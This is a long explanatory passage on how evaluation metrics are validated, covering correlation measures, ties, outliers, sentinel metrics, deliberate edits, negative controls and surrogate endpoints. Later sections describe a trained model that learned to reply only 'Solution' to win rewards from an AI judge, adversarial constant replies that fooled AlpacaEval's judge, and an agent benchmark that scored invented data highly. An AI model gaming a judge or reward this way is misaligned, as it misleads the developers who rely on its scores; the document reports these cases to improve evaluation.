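Researchers usually check how well a metric tracks quality by comparing it with people's ratings. They collect outputs from several systems, ask people to rate them, compute the metric on the same outputs, and calculate how closely the two sets of scores agree. This is the most common form of meta-evaluation, the evaluation of an evaluation metric. Machine translation has an unusually long record of these comparisons because WMT has run them every year since 2007.

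WMT's ratings come in several forms. In direct assessment, raters score each translation from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark the errors, and the translation generally loses 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one.

### Single outputs and whole systems

Researchers can measure a metric's agreement with human judgements on individual outputs, or average each system's scores and compare the averages. The results can differ greatly. Suppose two systems' true average scores on a metric differ by 0.2 points, and the scores for individual outputs vary randomly around those averages with a standard deviation of 2. If an evaluator compares one output from each system, the better system gets the higher score about 53% of the time. With averages over 1,000 outputs each, the better system gets the higher score about 99% of the time.

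Averaging doesn't remove a systematic error. If a metric rewards length and one system writes longer answers, a larger sample makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong winner. The check should therefore match the decision the metric will inform. A company choosing which system to release needs evidence that the metric agrees with human judgements of whole systems, while a developer who generates 16 answers and keeps the best needs evidence that it agrees with human judgements of individual answers.

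### Correlation and pairwise accuracy

Pearson's correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is high when the points lie close to a straight line. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's formula applied to ranks, so it ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

Kendall's correlation uses pairs. A pair is concordant if the metric and the raters prefer the same output, and discordant if they prefer different ones. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties,

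Kendall's τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

pairwise accuracy = C / (C + D) = (1 + τ) / 2

The better-performing version of *AutoMetrics* reached Kendall correlations of 0.15 to 0.38 on five tasks. If there were no ties, it would have chosen the better of two outputs 57% to 69% of the time.

Pairwise accuracy counts a narrow win and a clear win equally. Soft pairwise accuracy, which WMT now uses for whole systems, takes confidence into account. A significance test on the human ratings estimates how confident an evaluator can be that system A beats system B, and the same test on the metric's scores gives a second estimate. The pair's score is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two estimates. If the ratings give 95% confidence and the metric gives 55%, the pair scores 0.60. If the metric gives 45%, the pair's score drops to 0.50, while ordinary pairwise accuracy drops from 1 to 0.

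| Measure | Decision it suits |
|---|---|
| Pearson | Estimating how much better one output or system is |
| Spearman | Ordering a whole leaderboard |
| Kendall or pairwise accuracy | Choosing between two outputs or systems |
| Soft pairwise accuracy | Choosing between systems when some differences are too small to be sure of |

### How much ten systems can show

WMT has typically had 10 to 15 systems per language pair, which is few for estimating a correlation. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is to convert the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

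z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

If a metric's scores correlate with human ratings at r = 0.8 across ten systems (n = 10), Fisher's z is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.38. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.36 to 1.84, which corresponds to correlations from 0.34 to 0.95, so the metric might be mediocre or excellent. With 50 systems and the same r, the interval for the correlation would run from 0.67 to 0.88. Rating more outputs from the same ten systems would make each system's average more precise, but n would still be 10.

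*Tangled up in BLEU* shows that a metric's correlation with human scores can change sharply depending on which systems are compared. Among German–English translation systems from 2019, BLEU, a word-overlap metric, had a correlation of 1 with human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 for those ranked first to fourth. Similar swings appeared throughout the quality range, so a poor correlation among the best four systems is weak evidence that metrics fail on good systems in particular.

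### Unreliable ratings lower the ceiling

Random errors in the ratings make every metric look worse. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of metric × reliability of ratings)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error. Researchers can estimate it for ratings by having two people rate the same outputs independently and correlating their answers. A metric computed by a fixed program has a reliability of 1, so its correlation with the ratings can be at most the square root of the ratings' reliability.

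Suppose two raters' scores correlate at 0.5. Averaging k such raters gives a reliability of 0.5k / (0.5 + 0.5k).

| Raters per output | Reliability | Highest possible correlation | Observed for a true correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

The same metric can therefore score 0.57 in one study and 0.75 in another. The top row also shows that a perfect metric would correlate at 0.71 with a single rater, while a second person would correlate at only 0.5. A metric may therefore correlate with a rater better than another person does only because its scores are less noisy than that person's. This matters for interpreting WMT's 2025 results, because the organisers, Lavie and colleagues, collected two ratings for most translations and can treat one as a human "metric" to compare with the automatic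 ones.

### A few very bad systems

A single extreme point can dominate Pearson's correlation. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag show this in *Ties Matter* (2023) by adding one outlier to a small set of invented scores. Pearson's correlation rises to 0.99, while Kendall's is 0.82.

The same thing happened at WMT in 2019, where two of the 22 English–German systems were so much worse than the others that nearly any metric would score them lower. *Tangled up in BLEU* recalculated the correlations without such outliers. YiSi-2, one of the metrics in the table, compares embeddings of the translation and the source.

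| Languages and metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German, YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh, BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati–English, BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| English–Russian, YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |

YiSi-2's correlation of 0.92 came almost entirely from its low scores for the bad systems. Among the other 20 systems, its scores had no linear relation to quality.

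To find outliers, the researchers calculated how far each system's human score was from the median, and divided this by 1.483 times the median of all such distances. They removed systems with a result above 2.5. They used medians because an extreme score would inflate the standard deviation, making the outlier harder to detect. They ignored the metric's scores at this step because a large error in a metric's score for a system is evidence about the metric. In the Gujarati–English row, BLEU's correlation rises after the removal because most metrics had scored the outlier too highly. Publishing only the correlation without outliers would have concealed that error, so a study should report the correlation both with and without them.

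The researchers also examined 1,362 pairs of systems. Even when one system scored 3 to 5 BLEU points higher, people found no significant difference in about a quarter of cases. More than half of the wrong decisions made by any one of five metrics were made by all five. Agreement among several metrics is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent opinions.

### Tied scores

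Good translation systems often produce equally good translations. In the 2022 WMT data, Deutsch and colleagues found that 53% of pairs of English–German translations had the same human score, usually because neither translation contained an error. Metric-X, a trained metric with continuous scores, gave the same score to both translations in fewer than 1% of pairs, while a GPT-4 judge did so in 70%.

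In an example adapted from their paper, people find 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 errors in six translations. Metric A predicts 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and Metric B predicts 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Of the 15 possible pairs of translations, Metric A gets only the last two translations in the wrong order, while Metric B assigns different scores within all six pairs that people rated equal. Yet the versions of Kendall's correlation that WMT used between 2010 and 2020 give Metric B a perfect 1 and Metric A 0.78, because they leave out pairs that people rated equal.

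Deutsch and colleagues instead count a correctly predicted tie as a correct answer:

accuracy with ties = (concordant pairs + pairs tied in both) / all pairs

Metric A now scores 14/15, or 0.93, and Metric B 9/15, or 0.60.

This change also closes a loophole that arises when researchers calculate a correlation for each source sentence and average the results, as they often do. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, the correlation is undefined and the sentence drops out of the average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded Metric-X's scores into a few wide bands, its correlation rose sharply because rounding had removed the hard sentences from the average.

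Counting ties disadvantages metrics with continuous scores, which almost never tie. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add tie calibration, which treats scores closer than some margin as equal and chooses the margin that gives the highest accuracy. Treating predictions within 1 error of each other as ties would raise Metric B from 9 correct pairs to 10. But Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) find in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* that choosing the margin on the test data favours continuous metrics, and they recommend choosing it on other data.

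### Metrics that cannot see what they judge

The source-only "sentinel" metric in the 2024 WMT results is one of three that Perrella and colleagues built by training networks to predict human ratings from incomplete information. Another uses only the reference translation. The third uses only the translation being scored, so its score can reflect fluency but not whether the translation means the same as the source.

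In the 2023 WMT comparison of individual translations, the translation-only sentinel ranked tenth, with an average score of 0.626, just above COMET's 0.622. The source-only sentinel, which is not given the translations it scores, ranked fourth on Pearson's correlation for Chinese–English, ahead of COMET and a GPT-4 judge.

A metric can correlate with human ratings of translations without measuring translation quality when researchers pool translations of different sentences. Suppose two translations of an easy sentence are rated 9 and 8, and two translations of a hard sentence are rated 4 and 3. A metric that gives 8.5 to every translation of an easy sentence and 3.5 to every translation of a hard one has a correlation of 0.98 with these four ratings. But it gives both translations of a sentence the same score, so it can't be used to tell which is better.

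Perrella and colleagues recommend comparing only translations of the same sentence. When they did so, the source-only and reference-only sentinels fell to the bottom of the Chinese–English ranking, and the GPT-4 judge rose from seventh to joint first. They suggest the judge rose because it had not been trained on human ratings, so it was less likely to have learned which sentences usually get low scores. Some of the large trained metrics that stayed ahead of the sentinels may still base their scores partly on what kind of sentence is being translated, alongside legitimate clues.

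Grouping by sentence suits a developer choosing the best of several translations, but it doesn't test whether a metric can show that a single translation is good enough to publish. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* and found that metrics often score error-free translations too low or flawed ones too high.

Grouping also doesn't remove the translation-only sentinel's advantage. *MetaMetrics-MT* (2024) presents 2024 WMT results in which this sentinel had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.734 for whole systems, against 0.697 for BERTScore and 0.663 for BLEU. The source-only sentinel scored 0.511, close to what a metric would get if it were always 50% confident when people are nearly certain, so 0.5 is a better baseline than 0 for the other figures. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* ranked metrics on individual translations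 from the same year with four statistics, and the translation-only sentinel's position ranged from sixth to sixteenth. Some of its success is legitimate, since fluency is part of quality. But a metric's score is little evidence that it checks meaning if this sentinel scores higher.

### What WMT changed in 2025

The 2025 evaluation kept soft pairwise accuracy for systems and tie-calibrated accuracy, grouped by source text, for individual translations. Its baselines included the source-only and translation-only sentinels, so readers can see what a metric would score without full information.

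The larger changes were to the data. Lavie and colleagues merged the competition for metrics that use a reference translation with the one for metrics that don't, and covered 16 language pairs. For 14 of these, raters marked errors and then gave an overall score from 0 to 100. The organisers also chose source texts that a program had predicted would be hard to translate. Raters then judged only the half that the systems had translated most differently.

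About 20 systems took part in each language pair, which would narrow the interval around a correlation of 0.8 to between 0.55 and 0.92. Harder and more varied texts should also produce clearer differences for the same rating budget, but they make the results harder to compare with earlier years. The simple reference-based metrics that did unexpectedly well on individual translations may have benefited from the new languages, the harder texts or the new selection, and the rankings alone can't show which.

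### Quality, length and fluency

A discriminant check tests whether a quality metric correlates more strongly with quality ratings than with something else. The score S from the worked example at the start would fail in all three populations, because it correlated more strongly with length than with quality.

Noise in human ratings lowers a metric's measured correlation with quality, an effect called attenuation. A program can count words without error, so the metric's correlation with length isn't lowered in the same way, and the correlation with quality looks too low beside it. DAE, the trained faithfulness metric from the study of summaries, correlated at 0.38 with human ratings and at 0.76 with copying. Noise alone could explain that gap only if the ratings had a reliability of 0.25 or less.

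*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) splits MQM translation errors into adequacy errors, which change the meaning, and fluency errors, which make the text ungrammatical or unnatural. In 26% to 33% of system pairs, one system was better on adequacy and the other on fluency, so no single score could agree with both rankings.

Across five datasets, the overall human ranking agreed with adequacy on an average of 96% of pairs and with fluency on 76%. A metric that measured adequacy perfectly and ignored fluency would therefore look almost perfect when checked against the overall ranking. The overall score is roughly the sum of the two, so whichever varies more between systems has more influence on the ranking. Adequacy had an average variance of 0.36 and fluency 0.12. This difference depends partly on how heavily the rating scheme penalises each kind of error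 and partly on which systems were compared.

Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, turn this balance into a setting that evaluators can choose:

β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

Calculated from the published variances, β was between about 0.69 and 0.88 in the five datasets. To reach a different value, the researchers give some systems more weight than others while keeping the weights as equal as possible. For example, if one system makes no errors, a second has an adequacy penalty of 2, and a third has a fluency penalty of 1, then β is 0.8 with equal weights. Reducing the second system's weight to about 7% and dividing the rest almost equally between the other two lowers β to 0.5.

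Shayegh and colleagues had earlier added synthetic systems to the comparison as a remedy, but Shayegh and Kazemi found them unrepresentative of real ones. Reweighting uses only real systems, but it can't determine the correct balance, which depends on the use. Someone who evaluates translations of medical instructions will probably want a higher β than someone who evaluates translations of advertisements.

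### Replacing the ratings with damaged text

In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) tried to validate metrics without human ratings, because most datasets that include them are in English. They asked a language model to rewrite correct reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication. A good metric should score more heavily damaged text lower, so they correlated each metric's scores with the damage levels.

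To test this substitute, they calculated the same kind of correlation on real outputs with human ratings. They then computed the meta-correlation, Spearman's correlation between the two lists of results. A value of 1 would mean that the metrics rank in the same order under synthetic damage as under human ratings. The table shows the range of meta-correlations over three language models, each prompted with and without examples.

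| Task | Meta-correlation |
|---|---|
| Questions in Czech | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| Czech–Ukrainian translation | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| English–Czech translation | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| English–Icelandic translation | 0.27 to 0.51 |

Results for news summaries varied even more, with values as different as 0.04 and 0.83. The high figures for Czech–Ukrainian translation are partly an artefact, because the standard version of ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, discards Cyrillic letters and so fails on Ukrainian text. ROUGE therefore ranks near the bottom whether metrics are judged on damaged text or against human ratings, which raises the meta-correlation just as a very bad translation system raises an ordinary correlation.

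The method looks useful for question answering, but too weak for choosing between translation metrics. Real systems rarely make errors in the orderly progression that a prompt describes. Eigler and colleagues acknowledge that a team working on a new task would also need some human ratings to learn whether the synthetic ranking is reliable there.

### When the metric and its check use the same passage

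Researchers sometimes validate a metric against another easy-to-compute proxy, such as a keyword search. If both use the same passage, they can agree because of its wording alone. In *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, Weon and Kang (2026) studied a score meant to find prompts that one model refuses and another answers. The score measures how much the openings of the two models' answers differ.

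AUC measures agreement as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The score had an AUC of 0.985 against a search for refusal phrases when both used only the first 50 characters of each answer, but 0.592 against judgements of the complete answers. In 11 of the 13 pairs that the search had flagged, the openings looked different and only one contained a refusal phrase, but both models went on to refuse. One model often began by announcing a "thinking process", while the other began with "I cannot".

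Weon and Kang propose an off-span re-read, which applies the same keyword rule only to text that the score didn't use. Searching the complete answer isn't enough, because it includes the opening, which the score used. If the agreement disappears in the separate text, the shared passage plausibly explains the original agreement. Some agreement may legitimately remain, because an opening helps to predict what follows. Weon and Kang therefore compare the remaining agreement with the amount they would expect if the true answer were the only link.

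They then ran a more controlled test on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, varying only the length of the opening. With 50 characters, the score's AUC was 0.184 higher against the proxy than against correctness. From 120 characters onwards, the gap was at most 0.045. Agreement with the proxy was highest at 50 characters, so a researcher who checked only the proxy would have chosen that length. It was the worst setting for identifying correct answers, with the score doing no better than chance.

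The re-read can't show what causes any agreement that remains. The keyword rule may be a poor proxy, or the opening may predict later wording for reasons unrelated to the property. The refusal result also depended on how the researchers labelled disputed cases, and only 3 of 11 outside cases supported using the method. The re-read also requires the full outputs, which had not been released by any of the studies on choosing between models that Weon and Kang sampled.

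### Biases that raters and metrics share

The attenuation formula assumes that raters' errors are random. If raters share a bias, such as a preference for confident answers, the bias raises their agreement and so looks like reliability. Suppose each rating is the sum of three independent terms, which are quality (variance 1), a shared bias (variance 0.5), and random error (variance 0.5). One metric measures quality exactly, and another measures quality plus the shared bias.

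| Metric | Correlation with one rater | Correlation with the average of very many raters |
|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Quality plus shared bias | 0.87 | 1.00 |

A metric that shares the raters' biases can correlate better with their ratings than an unbiased metric does. If two raters correlate at 0.75, for example, the attenuation formula puts the ceiling for a metric's correlation with one rater at 0.87, and a metric with the same biases can reach it. Collecting more ratings can make that metric look perfect, because averaging removes the raters' random errors but not their shared biases. Metrics trained on human ratings are especially likely to share biases with the raters who later test them.

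Different raters can help if they don't share the bias. Deutsch and colleagues consider MQM ratings by expert translators more reliable than the crowd ratings that WMT used before. But MQM counts one major error as five minor ones, and if every rater follows that rule, their agreement can't show whether that weighting is right for a particular reader. For some tasks, researchers can also use an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's impression, such as whether a program runs correctly.

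## Checking a metric with deliberate changes

A correlation with human ratings doesn't show whether a metric measures quality, tracks something that usually accompanies quality, or shares the raters' biases. An evaluator can often find out by deliberately changing one feature of the item being scored and recording how the score changes.

In the worked example, the correlation between S = 0.6Q + 0.8L and quality depended on the population, but a given edit changes S by the same amount in every population. Lowering an answer's quality by 1 without changing its length lowers S by 0.6, and adding 1 unit of length without changing quality raises S by 0.8, so the two edits reveal the formula's weights. A real network may respond differently to the same edit in different outputs, so evaluators need to repeat each edit on many outputs.

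### Editing outputs

The evaluator first decides which property the metric should track and which features should not affect it, then makes edited copies of a sample of outputs. The table shows example edits to an answer about a medicine.

| Purpose of the edit | Example | Score from a sound metric |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the quality and keep length and style | Change a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg | Falls clearly |
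| Keep the quality and change the wording | Replace words with synonyms | Hardly changes |
| Change only a nuisance feature | Put the same sentences in a bulleted list | Hardly changes |

Human reviewers should check some of the edited copies, because a rewording that looks harmless may drop a warning, in which case the score should fall. An edit can also change quality and the nuisance feature in opposite directions. If the evaluator adds a false sentence, quality falls while length rises, so a metric that mainly tracks length will rise when it should fall.

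*AutoMetrics* defines two numbers for this kind of test, using normalised scores:

sensitivity = share of outputs whose worse copy scores lower than the original

stability = 1 − average of |original score − score of the same-quality copy|

A language model proposes ways to damage the outputs in each dataset and makes the worse copies. The same-quality copies come from a fixed list of changes, such as rephrasing and reordering.

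The next table applies these definitions to two invented metrics and four answers. One edit adds a false claim, and the other says the same thing in fewer words.

| Human rating | A: original | A: false claim added | A: shorter wording | B: original | B: false claim added | B: shorter wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
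| 6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A researcher who looked only at correlations with the human ratings on the original answers would choose Metric A (0.98) over Metric B (0.71), but B does better when the answers are deliberately changed. Adding a false claim lowers A's score for only one of the four answers, a sensitivity of 0.25, and shortening the wording changes its scores by an average of 0.2, a stability of 0.80. Metric B has a sensitivity of 1 and a stability of 0.98. Metric A probably tracks length, which happens to match quality in these four answers.

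Neither stability nor sensitivity means much alone. A metric that gave every output the same score would have a perfect stability of 1 but a sensitivity of 0. Sensitivity also counts a tiny fall as much as a large one, so COMET could have a high sensitivity to wrong numbers even though it penalizes them only slightly. Comparing the sizes of the changes also helps. Metric B falls by an average of 0.2 for a false claim and changes by 0.025 for a shorter wording, a ratio of eight to one.

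The metrics that *AutoMetrics* generated had sensitivities between 81.0% and 97.8% on three datasets, against a baseline of 50%, but their correlations with human ratings were modest. This may be because a deliberately damaged answer can be far worse than the original, whereas two real answers can be almost equally good. High sensitivity to large faults therefore doesn't show that a metric can rank good systems.

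### A benchmark that rewarded invented data

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) used deliberate changes to audit their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. It tests AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. The agent must collect trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates, and submit the records with a summary and a log of its work.

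The scoring program compared the number of submitted records with the number stated in the summary, but never checked whether the records were real. Correct and invented records therefore both scored 0.987 out of 1 when the summary was consistent with them. An empty file with a tidy summary and log scored 0.648. When the researchers kept the correct records but made the summary contradict them, the score dropped by 0.398. A contradictory summary deserves some penalty, since the task includes writing a summary, but invented records deserve a much larger one.

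The researchers also varied the model. Two leading models had identical average scores of 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The software surrounding the model retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, so the choice of model hardly affected the score. Correcting only the scoring program left seven models tied, because the surrounding software had submitted identical files for all of them. When the researchers made the models handle retries, duplicates and submission themselves, and also compared the submitted records with the true ones, the scores of eight models ranged from 0.974 to 0.000. Some of the lowest scores may reflect difficulty writing out the full set of records rather than poor decisions about faults in the service.

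### Negative controls

The script without a language model was a negative control, a case where the evaluator already knows the ability being tested is absent. Random networks were also negative controls in the tests of autoencoder metrics, and their high scores weakened the evidence from trained networks.

An agent that does nothing is one of the easiest controls to run. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied it to τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In the airline part, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the booking database unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses therefore passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Leaving the database unchanged is the correct outcome in these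 tasks, but the test can't distinguish an agent that understood the ticket rules from one that did nothing. In the retail part, only 6% of the tasks are impossible, so this is much less of a problem there.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known constant-answer test in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. They studied AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. They submitted a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every instruction. Its length-corrected win rate was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified entry at the time. The same approach reached top-ranked scores on two other automatic benchmarks.

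But when the null model gave an ordinary constant reply, such as praising itself or asking the judge to pick it, its win rate was below 1%. The winning reply was designed to confuse the judge about which text it was supposed to compare, and the researchers refined it by automated search. The result shows that someone could cheat the benchmark, not that the judge normally favours empty answers. An evaluator who had tried only the ordinary replies would have concluded that the benchmark was safe, which is a weakness of negative controls. Two simple defences also failed. One kept the exact wording of the judge's instructions secret, and the other filtered out text to which a language model assigned a low probability.

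Later work found judges that accept simpler constant replies. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the judges received a question, the correct answer and a response, and had to decide whether the response was correct. The researchers noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The model had learned to write only openings such as "Solution", and the judge kept rewarding them.

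They then tested ten replies with no content, including single punctuation marks. On one set of questions, the open model Qwen2.5-72B accepted them as correct 51.4% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10.4%, and Claude 4 0.7%. The rates varied greatly between datasets and replies, so a judge that rejects one constant reply may accept another.

To repair the fault, Zhao and colleagues kept only the first sentence of each of 20,000 solutions and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples and trained two new judges. The smaller judge accepted none of the ten replies on that set of questions, though the added fragments included none of them. It also agreed closely with human verdicts on ordinary responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The larger judge still accepted a lone comma 5.1% of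 the time on another dataset. These results are good evidence that training can remove a known weakness, but Zhao and colleagues did not test the judges on replies like the one that won on AlpacaEval.

Benchmark developers have also begun to treat such controls as routine. Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist that includes suitable baseline comparisons and tests that an agent can't pass by guessing. They applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had faults in their scoring and seven had faults in the tasks themselves. They also recommend including a program that solves the tasks correctly, as a positive control that could reveal faults that lower scores. In one part of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, 13 of 46 tasks had broken because websites had changed, which lowered one agent's measured success rate by 28 percentage points.

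### Changing the system

Edits and controls test how a metric scores particular outputs. A developer also needs to know whether a change to the system that raises the metric will raise the target property. Medical researchers have long faced the same question. A trial that waits for deaths or heart attacks can take years, so they often measure a surrogate endpoint that responds sooner, such as a blood test or a scan.

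In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard for surrogates. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four conditions. The treatment Z must affect the true endpoint T, it must affect the surrogate S, and T must depend on S. The last condition is the hardest to meet:

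P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

A surrogate has to account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing whether the patient received the treatment shouldn't help predict the outcome. Similarly, outputs with equal scores on an AI metric should be equally good on average, whether they come from the old system or the new one. A developer can test this by asking people to rate equally scored outputs from both systems without telling them which system produced each one.

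### How a better proxy can accompany a worse outcome

Suppose a new training method makes a chatbot's answers more detailed. This raises a helpfulness metric by 1, and each point on the metric adds 0.5 to users' satisfaction. The method also makes the chatbot less accurate in ways that the metric doesn't detect, which subtracts 0.8. The total effect on satisfaction is

0.5 × 1 − 0.8 = −0.3

The method improves the metric, and the metric is positively associated with satisfaction, but satisfaction falls. Medical statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

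The correlation between the metric and satisfaction can remain positive even in the experiment that shows the harm. Suppose half of the answers come from each version of the chatbot, and within each version the metric has a variance of 1 and unrelated influences on satisfaction have a variance of 0.25. The correlation is then 0.71 within each version and 0.53 in the combined data. Checking Prentice's last condition reveals the problem, because answers from the new version are 0.8 less satisfying than equally scored answers from the old one.

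In a real case from heart medicine, people with frequent irregular beats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and certain drugs suppressed those beats. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes how a drug was approved on this basis before later trials found that it increased cardiac deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. It enrolled patients whose irregular beats had already decreased on the drugs, so the proxy had improved before the comparison began. According to the trial's 1991 report by Echt and colleagues, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) died over an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythms, but there were 43 such deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

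Passing Prentice's test doesn't prove that the treatment affects the outcome through the surrogate. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the surrogate and the outcome may have common causes. In the chatbot example, easy questions might raise both the metric and satisfaction. If the new version scores higher on every question, its answers that score 7 will include more answers to hard questions than the old version's. Comparing answers with equal scores would then mix the effect of the training method with the effect of question difficulty. Using the same questions for both versions doesn't solve this, because the answers with equal scores would still be to different questions.

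The standard is also hard to meet. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls its main requirement probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical trials, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. Few AI metrics could meet them either, since a single score rarely captures everything that a new training method changes. A developer may still find an imperfect metric useful if it usually moves in the same direction as the property.

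### Judging a proxy by the direction of an effect

*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) applies this weaker standard to online experiments, in which a company randomly gives users either the current version of a product or a changed one. The company wants to know the effect on a long-term outcome, such as purchases, but often decides using an early proxy, such as clicks. Directional accuracy is the share of experiments in which the effects on the proxy and the long-term outcome have the same sign. *PROXIMA* combines it with the correlation between the two effects across experiments and a "fragility rate", the share of user groups in which the effect on the proxy has the opposite sign to the overall long-term effect.

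Amudala tested the method on two public datasets. Criteo contains about 14 million observations from an advertising trial, which he divided at random into 50 simulated experiments. KuaiRec covers 7,176 users of a video app, from which he simulated 30 experiments. The best proxies had the right direction in all 50 Criteo experiments and 29 of the 30 KuaiRec experiments.

Launching every change would have been as accurate as following the proxies, because the long-term effect was positive in all 50 Criteo experiments and in 29 of the KuaiRec ones. In the one experiment where the change should not have been launched, the best KuaiRec proxies still indicated that it should be. The main reason to check proxies is to find out whether they can identify a harmful change, and the results provide almost no evidence that these proxies can.

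The 50 Criteo experiments are also parts of one trial. Each measures the effect of the same advertising on a different random group of users, so the results differ mainly by chance. One proxy, early watch time, moved in the right direction in all 50, even though its effects correlated at −0.16 with the long-term effects. Another, the rate at which videos pause to load, moved in the wrong direction in all 50, so reversing its sign would have given it perfect directional accuracy. This measure distinguished the two proxies only by whether they usually rose or fell.

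The fragility rates, 13% on Criteo and 68% on KuaiRec, are hard to interpret too. Small groups produce noisy estimates, and the method compares each group's proxy with the long-term effect on all users. If a change harms one group and benefits the rest, a proxy that correctly shows the harm counts as fragile.

Amudala acknowledges that the experiments are simulated and recommends testing the method on real ones. He also cites a 2023 study of 200 real experiments at Netflix, which is better evidence that early signals can work. Predictions from the first 14 days were consistent with the 63-day results 95% of the time, and the precision of launch decisions was 79%. Precision is more relevant to a team deciding whether to launch, because about one in five recommended launches was wrong.

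*AutoMetrics* reports a small test of this kind, which used its generated metrics to improve an agent for τ-bench's airline tasks and then measured success with the benchmark's own scoring. Success on 25 test tasks rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when the agent was optimised directly for the benchmark's score. Raising the proxy therefore raised the outcome. But each task accounts for 4 percentage points, and an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the full set under the same scoring.

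### New faults and new kinds of change

Edits test a metric only on the faults that someone thought to introduce. Asking a language model to propose faults, as *AutoMetrics* does, may add more, but the model can miss the same problems as the metric. Evaluators can look for missing cases by reading outputs that score unexpectedly high, especially after optimisation, and turn each new fault into an edit for later tests. Zhao and colleagues found the empty replies this way, in a training run that had gone wrong.

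Evidence from one kind of system change may not apply to another. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* notes that a marker can meet Prentice's criteria for one treatment and fail them for others. AI developers face a similar problem when they use small models to predict the results of training large ones. König and colleagues cite several studies in which such predictions held only while the mixture of training data stayed the same. They also cite evidence that small-model tests for choosing training data can fail when other training settings change.

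These examples concern small models used as proxies, but an evaluation metric's link to quality can also depend on what the developer changes. Suppose a team finds that a helpfulness metric and human ratings both rise as its models get larger. If the team then starts training a model to write longer answers, the earlier comparisons are weak evidence that a higher score still means a better answer. The team would need new ratings of outputs from before and after that change.

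## Whether reward-model benchmarks predict the trained model

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and answers, with one answer to each prompt labelled as the best by the benchmark's developers. The benchmark score is usually accuracy, the share of prompts for which the reward model rates that answer highest. But developers choosing a reward model want to know how good a policy trained against it will be.

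Benchmark accuracy and the result of training concern different sets of answers. The benchmark's answers, which usually come from other models, are its audit distribution. The answers the policy writes after training are the policy-induced distribution, which researchers can't collect before training. Benchmark accuracy is therefore a surrogate for the result of training, and researchers need to test how well it predicts that result.

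### Similar accuracy, different policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on preference data in which they had reversed different shares of the labels. They treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They then optimised a language model with 8 billion parameters against every reward model and calculated

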